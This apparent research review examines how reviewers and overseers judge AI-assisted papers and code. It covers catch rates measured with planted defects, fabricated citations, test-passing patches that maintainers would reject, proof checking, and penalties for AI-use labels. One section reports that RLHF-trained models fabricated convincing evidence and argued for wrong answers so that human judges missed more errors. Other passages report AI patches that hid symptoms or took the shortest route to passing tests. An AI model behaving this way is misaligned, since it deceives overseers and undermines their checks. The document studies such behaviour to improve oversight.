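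In the formula, this means a larger error variance for AI work. If that variance is 2 instead of 1, w falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the expected quality of the AI submission with a score of 1.2 drops from 0.35 to about 0.07. For poor scores, lower reliability raises the expected quality, because the score is weaker evidence that the work is bad. Onuchic notes that if two groups have the same average, members of the group with the less reliable test do worse than others when they score high and better when they score low.

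In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied one such feature, the complexity of the writing, in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured complexity from the length of sentences and words. Among preprints without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among LLM-assisted preprints they were less likely to have done so. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

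These are correlations, and the researchers' detector, which analyzed only abstracts, almost certainly missed authors who had heavily edited the LLM's text. Complex writing may never have been a dependable sign of quality. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports that harder-to-read papers were less likely to be accepted even from 2017 to 2023. This result seems to depend on which part of the paper is measured. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, repeated the analysis on abstracts instead of full papers and found the opposite relationship for the earlier years.

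Zheng's main experiment suggests that reviewers can adjust to a devalued feature without being told which papers are AI-assisted. It covers 32,638 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. In the early years, human ratings were 0.142 standard deviations higher for abstracts whose use of long, non-technical words was one standard deviation above average. By 2025 the difference was −0.015, close to zero. Because the papers had also changed over this period, Zheng compared the human ratings with a fixed standard, 81,850 reviews that a single family of LLMs had written in early 2025 for papers from all eight years. In the LLM reviews, the corresponding difference barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082.

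This comparison assumes that changes in the papers would have affected human and AI reviewers in the same direction, which is plausible but not certain. If that assumption holds, human reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary in all papers once it became easy to produce. An overseer worried about misleading polish can likewise tell reviewers to ignore it, without knowing any paper's origin. An AI reviewer whose standards were set in the past may need correcting because it can keep rewarding features that people have learned to discount.

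### Averages that go out of date

A group average describes past work, and AI models change quickly. Miguel de Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, describes how AI-assisted changes to his open-source project improved in successive waves. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old library for building terminal emulators, which provide a text command line. The first AI-written patches he found were in other people's copies of the code, and they hid symptoms without fixing the deeper bugs. In one copy, someone had apparently set an agent to fix every open issue, and the results weren't worth merging.

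He says that over the past year AI fixes went from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". He estimates that about 80% of the changes people now propose involve AI. Many still need work, often because the AI took the shortest route to passing a test. He runs AI code reviewers from Anthropic and OpenAI before reading a patch line by line, and they regularly find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He is grateful for the patches because users who once sent only a bug report now also send a starting point for the fix.

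This is one maintainer's impression, without counts. Selection may also account for some of the improvement, because the early patches he describes were mostly unsubmitted experiments, while the later ones came from people who thought their work was worth sending. But an overseer who still judged AI patches by the first wave would now be badly wrong about SwiftTerm. In the numerical example, if the average quality of AI work rises from −0.5 to 0 and the overseer doesn't notice, they will rate the AI submission at 0.35 when the correct figure is 0.60. Better review also protects overseers from their outdated beliefs. With the more accurate reviewer, the same belief gives 1.05 instead of 1.09, a difference too small to matter.

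An AI label also becomes less informative as AI use spreads. If 80% of submissions in the original example are AI work, the average for all submissions is −0.4, and learning that one is AI work lowers the starting estimate by only 0.1. A narrower group would be more useful. De Icaza complains about contributors he calls "Promptsplainers", who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back its output without understanding the code. Whether contributors understand their patch probably predicts its quality better than whether they used AI, and a maintainer can find out by asking. However, narrower groups contain fewer past cases from which to estimate an average.

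Outdated beliefs can persist because of how overseers get their evidence. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which an employer can try only one of two workers at a time and starts with the one who seems slightly better. In jobs where the employer hears only about failures, such as a night watchman's, the employer keeps that worker until something goes wrong and may never learn anything about the other. Software maintenance is similar, since people report bugs but seldom report that a patch still works. An overseer who starts with a mild preference for human patches may never accept enough AI patches to find out whether the preference is justified.

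Aigner and Cain doubted that employers' mistakes about groups could last, because competitors with more accurate beliefs would make more money. Journals and volunteer projects face much less of this pressure. A journal that underestimates AI-assisted papers loses some good ones but probably won't go out of business.

### Good submitters pay for the group average

Judging people by their group's average is unfair to those who are better than it, even when the average is accurate. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its AI guidelines. He sympathises with the project's wish to protect its volunteers, but argues that such rules penalise people for being honest. His team has another 60 to 80 improvements that it may now not share.

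Even without a ban, an overseer who combines the reviewer's score with the group average puts good AI work at a disadvantage. The next table uses the example's original averages to show how often a mediocre submission (quality 0) and one well above the bar (quality 1) would be accepted.

| Reviewer's error variance | Origin | Score needed | Accepted if quality is 0 | Accepted if quality is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
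| 1 | Human | 1.00 | 16% | 50% |
| 1 | AI | 1.50 | 7% | 31% |
| 0.1 | Human | 0.55 | 4% | 92% |
| 0.1 | AI | 0.60 | 3% | 90% |

With the less accurate reviewer, equally good submissions have a 50% or a 31% chance depending on their origin. Aigner and Cain recognised that their model had this effect at every level of ability. They did not consider it economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They thought paying both groups equally for equal scores would discriminate against the group with the higher average productivity, but accepted that a legal or moral definition of discrimination might differ from theirs.

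The argument for considering origin has some force here, because ignoring origin also does harm. If half of the submissions are AI work and the overseer doesn't know which, the expected quality of a submission with a score of 1.2 is about 0.497, just below the bar. The overseer would then reject the human submission as well, because of the lower average quality of AI work. More accurate review helps both groups far more than either policy, since it raises good work's chance of acceptance to about 90% whatever its origin.

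The fairness objection is weaker for AI use than for race or sex, because people can usually choose whether to use AI. But giving it up is harder for some people than for others. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more papers after they began using LLMs, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This is probably because LLMs save the most effort for people writing in a second language. A penalty on AI-assisted text would therefore hurt them most, even if their research was just as good.

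A negative belief about a group can also become true because people act on it. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models two groups of workers who are identical at the start. Workers can pay to acquire a skill, but employers see only an imperfect test result. If employers believe that fewer members of one group have the skill, they require a higher test score from that group. Acquiring the skill then improves those workers' chances by less, so fewer of them think it worth the cost, and the employers' belief becomes correct.

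Something similar could happen with AI-assisted work. Suppose that a contributor can raise a patch from quality 0 to quality 1 by spending an afternoon checking what the AI wrote. With the less accurate reviewer, checking raises the chance of acceptance by 34 percentage points if the overseer treats the patch as human work, but by only 24 if the overseer treats it as AI work. Under a well-enforced ban, checking doesn't raise the chance at all. Careful contributors may then stop checking or stop submitting, as de Icaza's team may do with Godot. People who send unchecked patches in bulk lose little from each rejection, so they have less reason to stop. The average quality of AI submissions would then fall, confirming the overseer's expectation of poor work.

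In Coate and Loury's model, no single employer can break this cycle, because workers decide whether to acquire the skill before they know which employer will assess them. Contributors to a software project usually know where they are sending a patch, so a project can give them a reason to check AI work carefully by announcing that work checked this way will get a fair review. Lowering the standard for AI work would not give them that reason. Coate and Loury show that a very low standard discourages effort as much as a very high one, because people who expect to be accepted anyway gain little by improving.

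## Measuring how well reviewers catch bad work

Under a merit rule, only review keeps bad work out. An overseer who adopts such a rule needs to know the catch rate, the share of defective submissions that review rejects. This rate should be measured separately for AI and human work, because a good average can hide a poor rate for one of them.

Suppose that 30% of AI submissions and 15% of human submissions are defective, and that reviewers never reject sound work. These figures are invented. The table shows the results for 100 submissions of each kind.

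| Work | Defective submissions | Catch rate | Defective work accepted | All work accepted | Defective share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 15 | 60% | 6 | 91 | 6.6% |
| AI | 30 | 60% | 12 | 82 | 14.6% |
| AI | 30 | 30% | 21 | 91 | 23% |

Even if reviewers catch defects equally well in AI and human work, accepted AI work is defective more than twice as often as accepted human work, because more of it was defective to begin with. If AI defects are also harder to catch, the gap widens to 23% for AI work against 6.6% for human work. Reviewers would have to catch about 84% of the defects in AI work to bring its rate down to 6.6%.

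Real reviewers also reject some sound work, which changes the calculation. If d is the defective share of submissions, c the catch rate and r the share of sound work that review rejects, then

defective share of accepted work = d(1 − c) ÷ [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − r)]

If reviewers who catch 60% of AI defects also reject 20% of sound AI work, the defective share of the AI work they accept rises from 14.6% to 17.6%. A catch rate therefore means little without r, the share of sound work rejected. A conference that accepted 23% of its papers by lottery would have a catch rate of 77%, but r would also be 77%, and its accepted papers would, on average, be defective as often as its submissions.

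### Planting known defects

An overseer can measure the catch rate by planting defects, since ordinary records don't show the ones reviewers missed. The overseer takes AI and human work that has passed careful checking, inserts one known defect into some copies and leaves the others clean. The copies go into the normal queue, where two reviewers assess each one without knowing that it is a test or seeing each other's verdict. The overseer then counts how many defective and how many clean copies the reviewers rejected, separately for AI and human work, and withdraws the test copies before anyone can publish or use them.

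Recording the reasons for each rejection also helps, since a reviewer may reject a defective paper because the topic is dull. Planting the same defects in AI and human work shows whether reviewers miss them more often in AI writing or code. But AI systems also make mistakes that people seldom make, so the overseer needs a second set of defects copied from earlier AI submissions.

Small tests give only rough estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted defects, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%. A small project could pool its results over a year or share test material with similar projects.

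*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. It cites a survey of peer-review research by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who helped run the experiment. Shah described the design in a 2025 NeurIPS session, *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*. At some point between 2022 and 2024, he and his colleagues wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text so that reviewers could not miss them by skipping an appendix. The conference's programme chairs cooperated, and the reviews came from the normal review process.

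One in 79 is about 1%, but all the reviews were of versions of a single paper, whose errors may have been unusually hard to see. Shah named generalisability as an important limitation. The count also covers only reviews that identified the flaw. Some reviewers may have rejected the paper for other reasons, so the count isn't the same as a catch rate. GPT-4 consistently found one of the three errors, sometimes found another when the researchers steered it, and never found the third.

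Researchers have run much larger tests on AI reviewers, which are cheaper and can read the same paper repeatedly. Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, planted errors in short computer-science papers written for the test, and GPT-4 found about half of the errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general problems such as contradictions. The researchers also submitted a copy of each paper without the planted errors to measure false alarms.

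The best of the twelve systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The choice of model mattered most. When the researchers simply asked three leading models for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on about 79,000 past conference reviews, found less than 3% in either field. A system can evidently learn to write what looks like a review without learning to find mistakes. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time, and these alarms were most often about mathematics.

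A weakness of every planted-defect test is that the experimenter chooses the defects, so the catch rate depends heavily on how hard they are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, made his errors subtler after AI reviewers caught nearly everything in his first set. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, had LLMs insert errors into computer-science papers and then filtered the errors, partly to remove the easy ones. In one set of papers, only 7% of the errors that GPT-5 inserted survived. A comparison of catch rates for AI and human work with the same defects is more trustworthy than either rate alone.

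Errors in published work can make the test more realistic. *To Err Is Human* (2025) introduced an error checker based on GPT-5. Human experts examined 316 possible mistakes and confirmed 263. The checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. Most were minor, and the increase doesn't show that AI caused them. But real reviewers let these mistakes through, so an overseer could start with them when choosing defects for the test.

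### Reviewing the same work twice

In 2021 the programme chairs of NeurIPS gave a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees. The committees didn't know about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, analysed the 882 papers that were still under review when the first reviews came out. The committees reached different decisions on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. This is much higher than 23.0% because most of the papers the committees agreed on were ones that neither accepted.

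If both committees had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1% of papers, and each would have rejected about 77% of the other's choices. Their judgments were therefore better than chance, but not by much. An earlier experiment in 2014 gave almost the same result. The committees were even less consistent in choosing papers for special presentation. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only 3.

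These figures measure how consistent reviewers are, not how often they catch bad work. Two reviewers who accepted every paper would agree perfectly without catching any bad ones. Much of the disagreement probably concerned how interesting or important a paper was. The conference normally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless someone found a "fatal flaw", and it rejected only four papers for such flaws after one committee had accepted them. A flaw that both committees missed would not appear in the results. The experiment does provide a value for w in the formula that weighs a reviewer's score against the group average. Under that model's assumptions, w equals the correlation between two independent scores, which was 0.575 for the committees' initial averages.

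Double review can also give a rough catch rate for natural defects if the reviewers list what they find. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects in a batch of AI patches, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second reviewer's 10, so the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60%. That puts the total at about 20 defects (12 divided by 0.6), of which the two reviewers together found 16 and missed about 4. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

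This estimate is too optimistic if some defects are hard for everyone, because both reviewers then find the same easy ones and miss the same hard ones. For example, Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through several general AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and none of the reviews raised the possibility that the researchers had left out unfavourable results.

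A second reviewer can raise the catch rate as well as measure it. If two reviewers each catch 60% of defects, miss defects independently of each other, and can each block a submission, together they catch 84%. In the opening example, this would cut the defective share of accepted AI work from 14.6% to 6.4%, slightly below the share for human work reviewed once. A second reviewer also increases the amount of sound work rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of sound work, again independently, together they reject 36%.

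The benefit of combining reviewers depends on their missing different things. When Litvak ran the same model three times, it found no additional errors, but pooling different models raised the total from 71 to 91. He didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 of the planted errors, so someone would have to sort through about 51 comments per paper.

### Why defects in AI work can be harder to see

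Careless work is often easier to recognize when a person wrote it than when an LLM did. In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) describe this difference in peer reviews. A person who hasn't read the paper tends to write a short, vague review, while an LLM that has misread it writes a long, orderly one full of invented details. A reader can find the LLM's errors only by comparing its review with the paper.

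Duan and Li had 18 experts assess LLM-written reviews, many deliberately prompted to be bad, and then tested automatic ways of finding the deficient ones. Programs that used measurable features such as length and tone did no better than calling every review acceptable, which would have been right 69% of the time. The researchers' own system, which checks a review's claims against the paper under review, was right 90% of the time and found about three quarters of the deficient reviews. The test covered only 90 reviews, all by one LLM, but the result suggests that reviewers of AI work should spend less time on how it reads and more on checking its claims against something outside the text.

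Training can make the problem worse. Developers often train LLMs with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, including wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of the time, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

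RLHF raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The next table shows the share of wrong outputs that people caught, calculated from the share they approved. It covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Caught before RLHF | Caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Arguments that judges of this task found convincing | 59.0% | 34.9% |
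| Questions | Answers that chatbot users preferred | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The drops on questions are close to the one from 60% to 30% in the opening example. The judges spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they weren't being lazy. Those models made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students had to rely on a few tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed them all.

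These results come from older models, and today's are far more capable. The judges also had little time. The experiment compared a model with an earlier version of itself, so it doesn't show that people catch fewer defects in AI work than in human work. The most useful finding for an overseer may be that when Wen and colleagues, in a side experiment, rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. How hard it is to catch an AI's mistakes therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, and an overseer should measure the catch rate again when submitters move to a new model.

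### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references are a recent and clear example of polished defects getting past reviewers. An LLM can invent a paper with a plausible title and authors, and nothing on the page distinguishes it from a real one. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1% of all accepted papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

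The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs large conferences on language technology, found non-existent references in more than 100 of the papers it had accepted for 2026 during final checks. Reviewers had already identified many other such references, and those papers had been rejected. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also found that review at earlier ACL conferences removed some of the papers with such references.

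Records like these let an overseer estimate a catch rate without planting anything. ACL gave no count for the review stage, but if reviewers had found 150 papers with fabricated references before the final check found another 100, their catch rate would be 60%, assuming the final check missed nothing. That rate would apply only to references, since a reviewer who never looks up a citation may still read the proofs carefully.

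Reviewers had little reason to look up every reference when they could assume that authors had at least seen the papers they cited. The maintainer who accepted Levin's kernel patch similarly trusted that Levin would not silently remove a marker. AI use makes these assumptions less safe, but the overseer can fix the problem without knowing a paper's origin, because software can look up the references in every submission.

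A citation can point to a real paper but misstate its findings, which is harder to check than whether the paper exists. In Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics test, a system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 47% of planted citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, apparently because the models' training had already covered the literature.

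### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how far automated tests can replace a maintainer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source projects and automated tests grade the results. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones that the projects had accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which.

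After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimated that they would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches were just untidy or broke the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the problem or damaged other code. An overseer who relied on the tests alone would have accepted all the rejected patches.

The adjustment matters because the maintainers also rejected 32% of the human patches, all of which had once been good enough to merge. Without that comparison, an overseer might have blamed AI for rejections that came from strict or inconsistent reviewing. The study measures acceptance, though, and nobody knows how many defects the maintainers missed. The AI systems also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would, and the newest of them dates from 2025. A project could repeat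 the blind comparison with current models and plant a few defects to measure what share the reviewers catch.

Measurements of review should also account for work that reviewers never see. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined changes written by AI agents in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written changes. If half of all defective changes skip review and reviewers catch 60% of the rest, the overall catch rate is only 30%.

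The researchers warn that such comparisons are fragile. Agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer. When calculating a catch rate, it seems safer to treat that developer as the author, and to test separately how many defects such developers find before they submit.

### Work that a machine can check

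A formal proof can establish the correctness of some work much more firmly than a test suite can, because tests try only particular inputs and a proof covers every case that its statement describes. The author writes the statement and the proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones no matter whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote them or how fluent the accompanying prose is. In the terms of the opening example, the catch rate for invalid proofs is essentially 100%, so knowing a proof's origin gives the overseer almost no further evidence about whether the stated theorem is true.

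The same method works for software if someone can state precisely what the program should do. For example, if an LLM writes a machine-checkable proof of a security property for a software library, a maintainer who runs the checker can rely on the proof without trusting the LLM or the company that made it.

The maintainer still has to read what the proof establishes. It might show, for example, that the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That would be a strong guarantee, since ordinary testing could try only a small fraction of those inputs. But it wouldn't cover larger inputs, or show that the library computes the right answer, since a program can return a wrong result without a memory error.

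A statement can also be true without capturing what its author intended. Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, because the author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, in mathematics, a theorem about all objects with certain properties is trivially true if no such object exists. A proof checker will correctly accept both proofs because they are valid.

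The reviewer's job therefore shifts from checking the proof to checking the statement, its definitions and any assumptions behind it. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so the reviewer can read them closely. Reviewers may still miss a forgotten requirement, since the seven errors that nobody found in Litvak's experiment were all omissions too. An overseer can test this the same way as any other review, by deleting a condition from a correct statement and seeing whether reviewers notice.

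A proof checker can confirm that a result is correct, but that doesn't make it easier to decide whether the result is worth having. Journal editors still have to judge whether a theorem is interesting, and project maintainers still have to decide whether they want to maintain a verified library. The two NeurIPS committees often disagreed on judgments like these.

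## How an AI label changes reviewers' judgments

An AI label is a statement that AI produced or helped to produce a piece of work. It can lower the ratings that people and AI reviewers give, even when the work is exactly the same. This drop is the label penalty. A proof checker avoids it because it gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof. An overseer who asks submitters about their AI use needs to know how large the penalty is before passing the answers on to reviewers.

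### Isolating the label

Researchers measure the label penalty by giving everyone the same work and changing only its stated origin. They assign the labels at random, so any difference in average ratings beyond chance comes from the label. In *Know Your Author*, for example, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had the LLM Claude write two very short stories. Some readers saw a story under a human writer's name, some under Claude's, and the rest with no author named.

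Comparing real AI work with real human work can't isolate the label, because the works differ too:

difference in ratings = difference in merit + effect of the label

Suppose papers with an AI label score one point lower than papers without one. They could be 0.7 points worse and lose another 0.3 because of the label, or they could be 1.3 points worse and gain 0.3 because of it. For this reason, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of how software reviewers treat AI-written and human-written changes, avoids attributing the differences it found to AI authorship. The changes that respondents remembered may also have differed in quality, risk and the contributor's history.

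*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing identical work under different labels can't show whether AI work is better or worse, because the actual source never varies. The method also depends on participants noticing the label. Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not correctly recall who the author was supposed to be.

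### Stories and poems

The largest set of experiments concerns creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, registering their plans before collecting the data. Participants read a poem or a short prose piece and were told that it came from an AI or from a person. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. A drop of that size would take about 0.3 points off a story that would otherwise score 5 out of 7.

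*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the work, reported that the AI label had no meaningful effect on short stories. The researchers' March 2023 experiment suggested that readers minded AI mainly when a poem seemed to express someone's own experience. The label lowered enjoyment of first-person poems from 4.99 to 4.58 out of 7, but hardly affected third-person poems (4.68 and 4.64). When the researchers repeated the comparison with prose, they found a penalty for both first-person and third-person writing, with no reliable difference between the two.

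The researchers then tried many ways to make the penalty larger or smaller, such as using alien characters, giving readers an article about AI's abilities, and giving the AI a name and a gender. Some of these seemed to have an effect in one experiment but not in the next. Describing the AI as a tool that people use didn't reduce the penalty either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories from 2018 to 2022, which were presumably written without AI. Attributing a story to an AI lowered its appeal by 0.393 points, and attributing it to a person using an AI lowered it by 0.390. Readers may therefore penalize a writer who reports some help from AI as much as one who says an AI wrote the whole story.

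Readers who saw the AI label also found the writing less authentic, and this statistically accounted for the penalty whenever Raj and colleagues measured authenticity. But the same readers gave both ratings, so they may have called a story inauthentic because they disliked it.

Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for the AI label among the 254 readers in their analysis. The stories averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no author. These averages and their spread imply that the AI label changed ratings by between roughly −0.64 and +0.24 points relative to the human label (95% confidence interval). A 6.2% fall would be about 0.29 points, well inside that range, so the experiment doesn't contradict the larger ones.

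The label had a much greater effect on beliefs about effort. Readers estimated that a story took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled human and 6 minutes when it was labeled AI. Within each group, those who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more. The AI label also reduced willingness to recommend a story among readers who disliked AI, but little or not at all among those who liked it.

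### Trust in the person who used AI

In *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) describe 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people on how disclosing AI use affects trust. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often.

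Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) found a similar effect on perceived competence and motivation in four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help, and rated those helped by AI as lazier, less competent and less independent than the others (PsyPost, *People who use AI may pay a social price*). The researchers' poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), adds a hiring task in which participants had a financial reason to choose well. Participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

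Neither result shows that a reviewer would rate the work lower. A client can trust a designer less and still like the logo, and the people who rated employees from descriptions had no work to judge. The findings matter most to an overseer certifying a person's skill or deciding whether to begin a long working relationship.

### Engineers reviewing code

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers evaluate the same Python code. Those who read that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. The effect size was d = −0.31, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation. An author rated average without the label would fall to about the 38th percentile with it.

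Almost all of this penalty came from engineers who had not adopted AI tools. Their effect size was −0.46, compared with −0.02 among adopters, who made up 41% of engineers at the large Chinese technology firm. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites these effect sizes and reports its own later experiment at Microsoft, where nearly everyone uses AI. In October and November 2025, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Above each piece was a note that ended with a statement that either AI had assisted with the code or the author had used no AI.

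The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or of its author. The effect on ratings of the author's competence was d = −0.07, and the confidence interval excluded a penalty as large as the one in the Chinese company. The experiment could detect bias, because the same engineers rated code about 0.15 standard deviations lower when its supposed author had a junior rather than a senior title.

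The two experiments agree better than their headline results suggest. Among the Microsoft engineers, 97.8% used AI to write code. If the effect size were −0.02 for AI users everywhere and −0.46 for non-users, it would average about −0.03 in a workforce like this. However, engineers who already think well of AI are probably quicker to adopt it, so getting sceptics to use the tools might not change their ratings.

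Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label. Butler and colleagues didn't ask them directly whether they had noticed it, but 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code. The result applies to a human author who used AI as a tool. In a 2020 experiment that Butler and colleagues describe, engineers rejected patches more often when the label attributed them to a machine working alone.

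### Experts, advice and science posts

Experts in machine learning did not penalise AI use in a 2026 study by Akpinar and colleagues, which Leysen and colleagues summarise. The experts rated three versions of a paper's abstract, one written by people, one written by an LLM and one edited by an LLM. Those who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the LLM-edited version most often. Perhaps readers without labels now suspect AI everywhere, so a label removes some doubt even when it confirms AI use. Todasco and Cesare's stories also had their lowest average when no author was listed, though that could be chance.

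Other results depend on what the researchers measured. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought an online worker had written it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate to a representative sample of UK adults but had limited effects on anything else. Yet *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages changed people's minds about as much with the label as without it.

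In an online experiment in China in spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of eight social media posts about food and health. GPT-4 had written all eight, four accurate and four misleading, and a random selection carried a red AI label. The label lowered credibility ratings for accurate posts by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised them for misleading ones. The participants were ordinary readers making quick judgments, but if reviewers reacted the same way, the label would make them reject more sound work and catch fewer defects.

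A meta-analysis of 440 comparisons from 172 studies, published up to 2023 and with 76,142 participants, found that consumers responded less favourably to AI on average (d = −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14). Effects in individual comparisons vary much more widely than that interval, and the expected range for a new comparison of the same general kind is −1.20 to +0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve with that spread, about a third favour AI.

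The average is only a loose guide to reviewing, but two of its breakdowns are useful. The studies cover robots as well as software, in fields from healthcare and finance to entertainment. The effect was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and close to zero (−0.05) when its autonomy was limited. In studies since 2020, people's feelings about AI still showed an average penalty (−0.17), but their beliefs and judgments did not (0.02).

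### Six AI reviewers and the ICLR 2027 statements

Conferences increasingly use AI to help review papers, so AI systems will read many of the required disclosures. These systems can be more sensitive to labels than people are. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared people and AI models as judges of literary style. Switching the human and AI labels changed people's rate of choosing the AI text by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' rate by 34.3 points.

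To test the statements themselves, Leysen and colleagues took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the text of each paper's AI-use section. The replacements followed the four levels of AI use they had found in real statements, from writing help to agents. In the agent version, AI tools had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, while the authors reviewed each step and took responsibility. The researchers also added a statement of no AI use and an AI author version, in which AI tools had done everything.

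Five of the six reviewers were LLMs from Anthropic and Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model that returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. The LLMs either gave a rating directly or wrote a review first. Each reviewer twice assessed every version it received, which produced 23,652 reviews. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon received only four of the statements, to save money.

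No reviewer gave significantly different ratings when told that AI had helped with writing, coding or research than when told that no AI was used. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 on a 0–10 scale, and no confidence interval extended below −0.21. An overseer can therefore rule out that these reviewers penalize AI assistance heavily on average, but not that they penalize it very slightly.

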